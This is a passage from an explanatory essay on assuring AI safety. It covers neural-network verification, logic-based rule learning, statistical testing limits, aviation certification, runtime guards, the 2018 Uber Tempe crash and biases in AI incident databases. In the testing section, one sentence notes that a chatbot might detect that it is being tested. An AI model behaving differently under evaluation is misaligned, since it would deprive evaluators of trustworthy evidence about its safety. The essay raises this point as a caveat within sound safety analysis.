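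Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks. The team decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous instruction, so the error was in the property. The proofs also don't show whether an aircraft that follows the instructions will avoid a collision, which Katz and colleagues left to later work.

### Why there is no quick method for every network

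Katz and his co-workers proved that questions of this kind are *NP-complete*. This means that anyone can quickly check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but a method that quickly answered every such question would also quickly solve a famous family of logic puzzles for which nobody has a fast general method.

The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The solver has to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and enter "not C" as $1 - C$. A single ReLU node is then enough to evaluate a clause with entries $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

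$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

The result is 1 if any entry is true and 0 if none is. Now build a network that adds up the $y$ values of all $m$ clauses. It can output $m$ exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who can say whether the network ever outputs $m$ has solved the puzzle. (A few extra nodes force the inputs to stay very close to 0 or 1.)

This result concerns the hardest cases. Many useful questions are much easier, and the tools have improved greatly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools each settled all 186 of the aircraft questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the contest. The runner-up settled 3,108, and its two developers built it in two months, mostly by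 having Claude write the code.

The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an aircraft network, and the winner settled all 18 questions about it. Each question covered only small changes to the pixels of one photograph, so this result does not show that verification has nearly caught up with modern AI. The winner settled only 123 of 200 questions about two vision transformers, which had at most 76,000 parameters each and use the same basic design as language models. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to what the tools can handle, and the type of network and the breadth of the question matter at least as much.

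*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts something similar for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. At one setting, it certified for 40 per cent of test inputs that tiny changes to the numbers representing the text would not change the model's next word or word fragment. With a less cautious safety margin, it certified 54 per cent, but some of those certificates were wrong. The researchers checked the more cautious margin by sampling, so the 40 per cent result is somewhat weaker than a proof. It also does not cover what the model would do if a user rephrased the request.

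Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 contest, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues would like every tool to eventually write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

The biggest obstacle to verification is stating the property to be proved, and a faster verifier would not remove it. When the input is five numbers, an engineer can write a condition such as "closer than 1,800 feet", but nobody can define, in pixels, the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Researchers therefore tend to prove that a network's answer stays the same when a particular photograph is changed slightly, even though that answer may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, object that people want a self-driving car to see accurately,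 rather than to be robust in this sense.

### Programs in general and rules in particular

Hand-written code is, in general, harder to verify in principle than a ReLU network of fixed size. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and Henry Rice later extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Such questions are called *undecidable*. A ReLU network of fixed size, however, always finishes after the same number of steps, and a computer with enough time could check all $2^n$ combinations of its $n$ units being on or off.

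Engineers avoid this problem by restricting the kinds of programs they write. Flight software normally limits how many times each loop can run and does not request new memory in flight. In 2003 a French analysis tool called Astrée proved that the Airbus A340's main flight-control program, 132,000 lines long, was free of run-time errors. Such errors include the numerical overflow that destroyed Ariane 5. The proof covered the whole program and every input in the stated ranges, which is far more than anyone can prove about a network that interprets camera images.

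Rule languages vary in the same way. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes Prolog, a popular logic language, as able to express any computation, so Turing's result applies to it. Some programs that learn rules use only Datalog, which has no function symbols. A function symbol such as *next(x)* lets rules create new objects endlessly, like *next(next(x))*. Datalog rules can mention only objects that are already listed. Given 100 aircraft, there are at most 100 × 100 = 10,000 facts of the form "A conflicts with B", so a computer can derive all the true ones and stop.

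Plain Datalog is so restricted that it can't express even the one-line braking rule, because that rule divides distance by speed. Despite this restriction, whether a property holds for every possible list of objects can still be undecidable, although checking any one list is routine.

### Learning rules instead of weights

*Inductive logic programming* (ILP) is a way for computers to learn readable rules, which may be easier to check. The user supplies examples, counterexamples and background knowledge, and the program searches for logical rules that fit. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021) lists ILP's attractions, which include learning from very few examples, often just one, and producing rules that people can easily read. Comparing ILP with deep learning is the most useful way to judge what symbols contribute to safety, because both learn from data.

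| Property | Inductive logic programming | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Users can add a requirement to the background knowledge, if they can express it in logic | Requirements mostly enter as penalties in training, which the network can trade off against other things |
| Robustness | Renaming or duplicating data does not change what the rules mean; reversing one example can change all of them | Small random changes rarely matter; deliberately chosen ones can |
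| Bias (the assumptions that take learning beyond the data) | Users choose the vocabulary, form and maximum length of the rules | Users choose the architecture; nobody fully understands which solutions training favours |
| Verification | Hard in the worst case, often easy in practice | Hard in the worst case, and practical only for some networks and narrow questions |
| Editing | Users can add or delete a rule | Users usually retrain, with side effects they can't fully predict |
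| Transparency | People can read the rules and follow how the program found them | People need separate tools, which explain only part of the network |

For example, suppose we want to verify that a set of learned rules never clears two aircraft for the same runway. We add the statement "two aircraft are cleared for the same runway" to the rules and use a logic program to work out the consequences. If the program reaches a contradiction, the rules forbid the situation. If it doesn't, the result usually helps to show which rule is missing.

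Inductive logic programming (ILP) is not clearly better than neural networks on robustness. A single mislabelled accident could overturn its rules but would barely affect a network trained on a million scenes. ILP systems that tolerate noisy data avoid this problem, but some of them then treat a requirement as a preference instead of a guarantee. An expert can control ILP's bias by restricting which rules the program may consider, but tighter restrictions bring the expert closer to writing the answer by hand and may exclude the rule the program needs.

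The evidence that readability helps is also limited. In one experiment with 16 people, those who had the learned rules could apply a concept they hadn't managed to work out themselves, but complicated rules helped less.

ILP's larger problem is that it performs far worse than neural networks on almost every task. It needs tidy symbolic data, and deep learning has taken over fields where ILP once did well, such as protein structure prediction. Part of the gap may reflect effort, since only about 130 researchers worldwide were working on ILP around 2020, fewer than at a single large deep-learning laboratory. But many everyday concepts don't seem to reduce to rules at all. Using a neural network to supply the symbols extends what ILP can do but removes most of its safety advantages, because the network's mistakes enter the logic as facts.

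A more promising use of ILP is drafting specifications. People give examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, the program generates a rule from them, and people correct the rule before anyone uses it to constrain a different system.

### How much testing would be enough

When nobody can prove a property, engineers test. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial. The chance that it passes $n$ trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 per cent confident about the worst plausible failure rate, we look for the $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

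$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\,\ln(1-p) \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. A system that passes 3,000 trials without a failure probably fails less than once in 1,000 trials. The calculation does not depend on whether the system is learned or rule-based.

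Aviation regulators want failures that would bring down an airliner to be so rare that none is likely in the lifetime of the whole fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into about one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running day and night. The target for cars is easier, but showing that driverless cars kill fewer than one person per 100 million miles, roughly the American average, would take 300 million miles without a death. Showing that they are ten times safer would take three billion miles.

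Even these figures are valid only if testers draw the trials at random from the conditions of real use, recognise every failure, and have reason to think that the future will resemble the past. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adds that software fails because of faults in its design, not because it wears out at random as a valve does. She considers random failure rates the wrong tool for finding such faults. That is a fair warning, but a failure rate can still be estimated, because which inputs turn up is partly a matter of chance, even though a given input may make a program fail every time. If the inputs change, the old estimate no longer applies.

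For this reason Khlaaf wants developers to define the conditions in which an AI system is supposed to work before they make claims about its safety. Engineers can do this for a brake, but a general-purpose chatbot is not limited to a fixed set of conditions, so testers cannot draw a random sample of its future uses. Even if they could, the model might detect that it was being tested.

Rules with few inputs are easier to test thoroughly. The one-line brake uses only two numbers, so a tester can try combinations of them on a fine grid and know that nothing else can affect the result. A network that processes a camera image has millions of inputs, any of which might matter.

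### What examining the design adds

Airliners enter service without 342,000 years of testing because, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, regulators also rely on evidence about how engineers designed and built the software. A short calculation shows why this evidence helps so much.

Suppose a system has run for $n$ hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, its chance of surviving another $m$ hours is $n/(n+m)$. For the next $10n$ hours, that is one chance in 11. Now suppose that a thorough examination of the design had already made us 95 per cent confident that the system contained no dangerous fault. The chance of surviving another $m$ hours is then at least the lowest value of

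$$\frac{0.95 + 0.05\,e^{-\lambda(n+m)}}{0.95 + 0.05\,e^{-\lambda n}}$$

over every failure rate $\lambda$ that a faulty version might have. For $m = 10n$ this comes to about 96 per cent. The test has raised the guaranteed figure by little more than one point, and the examination supplied all the rest.

For hand-written flight software, the case for being 95 per cent confident rests largely on DO-178C, a 2011 standard that both American and European authorities accept. Developers start with what the aircraft needs, break it down into requirements for the software, and break those into requirements detailed enough to code from. Then they record which lines of code implement each requirement and which tests check it. These records show them which requirements still have no code, and which code meets no requirement, which they must remove unless someone can justify it.

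Developers following the standard also check whether the tests exercised the code. For example, a brake might operate if the time to collision is under 2 seconds and the speed is over 5 km/h. At the strictest level, tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here. Both conditions hold in the first, only the time condition fails in the second, and only the speed condition fails in the third.

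A trained network breaks this chain in the middle. The requirement might be "detect pedestrians at 50 metres", but no particular weight implements it, and no engineer can say what a given weight is for. Measuring test coverage doesn't help either, because the network's behaviour is in its weights. The program that runs the network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, so a single image may exercise every line, giving complete coverage but almost no information about how the network behaves.

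The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing a substitute called learning assurance. In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks developers to define the operating conditions, show that the training data represent them, and provide evidence that performance carries over to new data. The guidance covers only networks that stop learning before they enter service, and EASA did not yet expect to accept learned parts at the two most critical levels. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on draft specifications, NPA 2025-07, for systems that assist people or share tasks with them.

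The US Federal Aviation Administration has gone into less detail. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan and sets no requirements. It treats AI that is fixed after training separately from AI that keeps learning, and proposes starting with low-risk uses and building on experience. US and European industry committees have been working on a joint standard for learned components since 2019.

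This caution seems justified, because good data and test results are evidence that a network works but do little to show that it contains nothing besides the intended function. But DO-178C checks code against requirements, so it can't be relied on to catch bad requirements such as those for MCAS. Bloomfield and Rushby are also skeptical of replacing networks with symbolic AI. Rules that are sensible individually can be inconsistent or incomplete as a set, and a valid deduction can still reach a false conclusion if its premises are false.

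### Guarding a learned part with a simple one

Bloomfield and Rushby propose that engineers stop relying on the learned part. A second, simpler component, which they call a *guard*, monitors the learned part and overrides it when it is about to break a safety rule. Engineers then need strong evidence only about the guard.

Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that has to stay inside a particular block of airspace. A network can fly it in any way within that block. The guard gets the aircraft's position from ordinary navigation equipment, and an ordinary guidance system takes over if the aircraft approaches the boundary, so people can trust the boundary without understanding the network. Designers can sometimes make a guard possible by changing the job, as when they give a driverless shuttle bus its own track instead of a lane in traffic.

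In a self-driving car, the guard needs the positions of pedestrians, which usually only a learned system can provide. Engineers can thoroughly verify the rule "do not drive into anything on this map", but it won't protect a pedestrian who is missing from the map. The written safety check that worked well in Le Large and colleagues' study got everyone's exact position from the simulator. A guard could use cruder sensing that engineers can verify, such as a radar that reports any large object ahead. But it would then brake late and hard, sometimes unnecessarily, and it would miss a car approaching from the side.

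Another possibility is to use two learned systems, built separately, and hope that they don't fail together. The attraction is obvious. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes only 30,000 hours of clean testing, which 100 copies can finish in under two weeks. If two such systems fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million. But the correct formula is

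$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{first fails}) \times P(\text{second fails, given that the first has})$$

and some scenes are hard for any system. If the second system fails in one out of ten cases that defeat the first, the combination fails once in 100,000 hours, a thousand times as often as the simple multiplication suggests. To prove that the failures are independent, engineers would have to test the pair for about as long as they had hoped to avoid. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that varied systems usually do better together than alone, and doubt that anyone can say by how much in a particular case.

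### Having models write the rules

Guards need rules, and large rule sets take a lot of work to write and maintain, as Digital found with XCON. Two recent projects use neural networks to write the rules and logic to do the checking.

In *World2Rules*, Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026) tried to learn what makes movements on airport runways and taxiways dangerous. A language model turned accident and incident reports into logical facts, and a model that can read images did the same for maps of routine traffic. An ILP program then searched for rules that fitted the accidents but not the routine traffic. On F1, a score that falls when a system misses real dangers or raises false alarms, the rules did 23.6 per cent better than a purely neural method and 43.2 per cent better than a combination of neural networks and logic without the repeated checks used in *World2Rules*.

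Those checks remove facts that the language model invented, as intended, but they could also remove a real, unusual kind of accident. The program accepts a new report only if some set of rules can fit it and everything accepted so far with perfect accuracy. Otherwise it removes examples from the report or discards the whole report. At the end it deletes any rule that explains fewer than a fifth as many accidents as the best-supported rule. A safety rule for a rare accident may be the one that matters most. Sending the discarded reports to a human investigator would be a simple precaution.

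*Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) starts from goals instead of accidents. An expert writes a goal in plain English, such as responding correctly to a sudden obstacle. A language model breaks the goal into conditions, merges duplicates, translates the conditions into logic, and classifies which are necessary and which are sufficient. Automated reasoning software then checks for contradictions and violations of stated safety properties. The method is so far a proof of concept in two driving scenarios.

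The reasoning software can be right about the formulas and still approve a bad rule. If the expert asks for a safe distance from pedestrians and the model writes "at least one metre", the software will find no logical error, even if the rule applies at 50 km/h. Rehan and colleagues ask the model to explain each translation, which gives a reviewer something to check. The system's safety then depends on that reviewer, much as XCON's depended on its maintainers.

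### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from about 70 km/h, the car could have stopped within the distance it travelled at that speed in roughly a second and a half.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that the software classified the pedestrian first as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a vehicle again, and then switched between the two for about a second. It classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, as "unknown" at 1.5 seconds, and as a bicycle again at 1.2 seconds. The problem was partly due to a fixed scheme for deciding which sensor to rely on.

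Better classification would have helped, but to avoid Herzberg the car only needed to know where she was going. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the software discarded her earlier positions every time it changed its classification of her, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Because of these human design decisions, the software failed to predict her path when its classification was uncertain.

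Another written rule made the crash worse by delaying the braking. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they had the software wait one second after detecting an emergency, to let the system check the danger or the human operator take over. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, so the pause left only 0.2 seconds. If the car had braked immediately at 7 metres per second squared, and the brakes had acted instantly, it would have hit her at about 28 km/h instead of about 63 km/h.

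The last safeguard was the human operator, who was supposed to watch the road but had been looking at a phone. Investigators named this failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

The car also had a guard of the kind that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, an emergency braking system that Volvo installed at the factory. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

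## What incident records show

The Tempe crash left unusually good records. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites a study in which Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk from the public documents. But even these records aren't enough to divide the harm among learned software, written rules and people, because a steadier classifier, immediate braking or an attentive operator might each have saved Herzberg. Attributing her death fully to each would count it three times, and splitting it into thirds would be arbitrary. It makes more sense to estimate how much harm a change to each part would have prevented, but for most incidents the public records aren't detailed enough even for that.

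### How a news story becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, is one of the largest public collections of such cases. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document, and editors decide which incident it belongs to, so ten articles about one crash count as one incident. In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the AIID home page was 1828.

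The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires each incident to involve a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and harm or near harm. Editors also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. An invented legal citation counts if a lawyer files it in court, but usually not if someone catches it in a draft. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually doesn't, because a built-in safeguard worked. The database therefore contains little evidence of how often safeguards succeed.

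The database's editors record allegations and do not investigate them. Richards and her co-authors studied 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and say the database relies mainly on the press. The editors have tried to get explanations from the companies involved, but only 5.8 per cent of the incidents added since they started trying have an official response.

### Inferring the technique

Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* describes the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, an attempt to add the missing technical information. An annotator starts with the system's goal, such as translation, which press reports nearly always make clear. The annotator then checks which technologies are listed for earlier incidents with the same goal, and combines this with expert knowledge to choose a likely technology for the new case. A similar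 search by both goal and technology suggests a technical cause. The annotator marks each label "known" if it is almost certainly right and "potential" if it is probably right.

In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The press had reported that Facebook was moving to neural networks for translation, so it was fairly clear what kind of technology was involved. The annotators suggested too little training data and bias in the data as possible causes, based on failures of other translation systems. Those are reasonable guesses, but they didn't come from examining Facebook's system.

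Of the labels on the first 41 incidents, 51.32 per cent were only "potential", because press reports contain little technical information. Annotators can also repeat earlier mistakes. If early annotators wrongly assume that a certain kind of product uses a neural network, later annotators will find that label when they look for similar cases.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 annotators had labelled 188 of the more than 750 incidents then in the database. The database's *GMF* page gives current counts for the five most common technologies at each level of certainty. A dash in the table means the label is not among those five.

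| Technology label | Incidents, "known" | Incidents, "potential" |
|---|---|---|
| Visual object detection | 74 | 22 |
| Image segmentation | 50 | – |
| Convolutional neural network | 47 | 39 |
| Face detection | 36 | – |
| Distributional learning | 26 | – |
| Transformer | – | 33 |
| Regression | – | 24 |
| Conditional logic | – | 20 |

We can't add up the rows, because one incident can have several labels. Three of the five most common "known" labels also describe a task, such as detecting faces, without specifying how the system does it. "Conditional logic", the label closest to a hand-written rule, has 20 potential cases and at most 26 known ones, because it isn't in the known top five. The convolutional neural network, a design common in image recognition, has 86 cases in all. Learned systems therefore outnumber rules among the labelled incidents, but those incidents weren't chosen to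 represent the harm that software does.

The most common known cause is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents, as people who worry about distribution shift would expect. But the taxonomy covers only technical causes, so it has no label for human decisions such as a minister ignoring legal advice. Its first annotators were machine-learning researchers and engineers.

### Accident or intention

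The AI Incident Tracker, run by the MIT AI Risk Repository, uses a language model to sort the whole database by intent, type of risk and other features. It classed about half of the incidents as intentional. Malicious actors were the largest category of risk, ahead of failures and limitations of AI systems, and the systems' most common purpose was making deepfake videos. Only 2 per cent of the incidents happened before deployment.

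These figures support the view that misuse causes more harm than malfunction, at least among reported AI incidents. The 2 per cent figure is much weaker evidence, because the AIID's rules normally exclude errors confined to testing. The tracker also does not classify systems as learned or rule-based, although deepfakes come from learned ones.

The share of incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. The number of these failures could still have risen. For example, if they went from 60 of 100 incidents to 90 of 300, their share would halve while their number rose by half.

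The cause labels also don't clearly show who or what was responsible. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page has machine-made labels for 988 incidents, which list the main cause as AI in 699, people in 281, and something else in 8. Yet 416 incidents are labelled intentional. Since only 289 incidents have a main cause other than AI, at least 127 of the intentional ones must be attributed mainly to AI. One reason may be that the definition treats "generating harmful content" as an action of the AI itself, so a scammer's fake video can be attributed to the software that made it.

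Robodebt's labels are even less consistent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 57* lists the main cause as "AI" and the outcome as "unintentional", while *Incidente 57*, the Spanish version of the same entry, lists them as "human" and "intentional". Neither version includes an explanation for the difference. Both pairs of labels are defensible, since an automated calculation produced the wrong debts and people had chosen to use it.

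MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test of the tracker's classification method. Two people with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents separately, then agreed on final answers to compare with those of eight language models. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the two people scored only 0.31 on how severe the harm was. Four of the models did worse than chance at assigning risk levels under the EU's AI Act. With clearer instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level of agreement on all five classifications. But the researchers had used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions, and the human level of agreement on severity was a low standard to match.

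### Why the counts are not rates

The definition of an AI incident leaves out most ordinary software. Horizon, an accounting program whose bugs sent people to prison, does nothing that the AIID's guide lists as AI, such as prediction or perception, so its bugs would seem to be out of scope. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also requires an incident to involve an AI system. Robodebt got into the AIID anyway, though annotators from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology noted in its entry that the system was probably rule-based and did not meet their definition of AI. Even with a few such exceptions, the database is not a fair sample of rule-based failures.

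Reporting is also voluntary, so the entries depend on who looks for incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026. At least 15 of them, about 10 per cent, concern Kosovo, which has roughly 0.02 per cent of the world's population. Atherton explains that reports about Kosovo's election led him to search the local press for earlier cases, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

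The press prefers novelty, so it is more likely to report a chatbot that gives bizarre advice than a benefits office that miscalculates the same payment every month. Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database (AIID) to contain too many spectacular events and prominent companies, and too few harms that happen inside private organisations or as "ordinary administration". Even for Robodebt, which began in July 2015, the database has no press reports from before 2016.

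Finally, nobody knows how many times people used the systems without harm. At least six of the 148 new entries involve Waymo's robotaxis, even though their injury-crash rate is well below that of human drivers. Crashes by people driving ordinary cars get no entry. Aviation does keep track of use, which lets the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* report that air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

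Totals depend heavily on the collection method. The OECD's monitor gathers news articles automatically and includes *hazards*, events that could plausibly lead to harm. In November 2026 the OECD listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the AIID's highest incident number.

### Robodebt counted three ways

Suppose an analyst managed to sort all 988 incidents by technique and found that 900 involved learned systems and 88, including Robodebt, involved rules. (The split is invented.) The AIID counts the whole Robodebt scheme as one incident, but an article in its entry puts the number of debts at 470,000. The number of people was lower because some had more than one debt.

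| How the analyst counts Robodebt | Learned | Rule-based | Rule-based share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 900 | 87 | 8.8% |
| As one incident | 900 | 88 | 8.9% |
| As one incident per debt | 900 | 470,087 | 99.8% |

The scheme is the same in every row, but learned systems account for more than nine-tenths of the incidents in the first two rows and almost none in the third. The third row is unfair because it counts individual harms for only one case. A voice-cloning romance scam in Taiwan, which allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people, is also a single incident in the AIID. Adding those victims would still leave learned systems behind. But if a chatbot with 500 million users gave damaging advice to one in 500 of them, and someone recorded those cases, they would add a million to the learned side and put it ahead again.

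Paeth and colleagues see no general solution to this problem. Editors hide the scale of the harm when they merge cases, but splitting them could turn every wrong translation or invented fact into an incident. The AI-assisted cyberattacks of autumn 2026 could likewise count as a few campaigns or as thousands of break-ins. An analyst can avoid some of this problem by reporting the number of events separately from the number of people harmed.

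### Where reporting is compulsory

Compulsory reporting reduces some of these biases, but the main American crash and recall records do not separate learned functions from rule-based ones either.

In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers and robotaxi operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, had been on at any time in the previous 30 seconds. NHTSA relaxed the rules in 2025 but kept them for the most serious crashes.

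The data still depend on which crashes companies learn about. NHTSA's first release, in 2022, contained 392 driver-assistance crashes, 273 of them involving Teslas. Teslas automatically send crash data to the company, while some other carmakers had to wait for a customer to complain. NHTSA also warned that it had not adjusted the figures for the number of vehicles or the miles they drove.

Companies must report the speed, the weather, any injuries and the software version, though they can ask the agency to keep the version and their account of the crash confidential. The form has no field for whether the part that failed was learned. The order does not cover cars whose only automation is an emergency brake, so the records would not include a crash caused by a faulty brake that runs on a one-line rule.

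Recall notices contain much more information about causes than news reports do. In 2024 Waymo recalled 672 robotaxis after one of them hit a telephone pole in an alley in Phoenix. The company said that the software had given the pole a low "damage score" and that the map lacked a hard edge for the road. But a reader still can't tell whether an engineer chose the score or a network produced it.

Medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), along with recalls made to reduce a risk to health. These duties apply to ordinary software as well as AI, so the FDA's records do not have the AIID's largest gap. In 2025 Branden Lee and colleagues matched 182 recalls to 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024. But a device can be on the FDA's AI list because of one feature and be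 recalled because of another. The FDA's standard causes for recalls include "software design", which could describe either a badly chosen threshold or a badly trained network.

Compulsory reporting greatly increases the number of recorded cases. Atherton's list of new incidents has one entry on the TruDi surgical navigation system, about a single patient's stroke, whereas the FDA has at least 100 reports about the system.

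Incident reporting in Europe will increase because the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The Act does not cover simple rules like Robodebt's, so it does not require reports of their failures.

### What a useful record would contain

To compare learned systems, rules and people, a regulator would have to collect the same information about all software that does a given job, whether or not anyone calls it AI. Each record would need:

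- the function that failed, the software version, and whether that function was learned, hand-written or a mixture;
- what people did, including deliberate misuse, ignored warnings and safeguards they had switched off;
- an estimate of whether the harm would still have happened if each of these had been different;
- the number of people harmed and how badly, with deaths, injuries and money kept apart;
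- the number of times people used that version, in miles, operations or decisions, and the conditions in which they used it.

The first three items would show where a change could have prevented harm. The last two would give the rates needed to calculate $\Delta$, if someone had also used the other kind of system on similar cases. A hospital group that used a simple score in some wards and a learned one in others could provide this comparison.

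Nobody could investigate every wrong bill and minor collision this thoroughly, but a random sample would be enough to estimate the share of incidents that involved a failure of a learned function. If a regulator had a complete list of incidents, it could examine 400 chosen at random and estimate that share to within about five percentage points, 19 times out of 20. Rare disasters would need separate investigation, because a sample of 400 would probably miss them.

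Some facts would still be missing. Paeth and colleagues point out that logs may be too sparse or may be destroyed, and that a customer may have altered the system in ways its developer can't see. Requiring companies to keep logs would help only if the requirement applied before the harm occurred.
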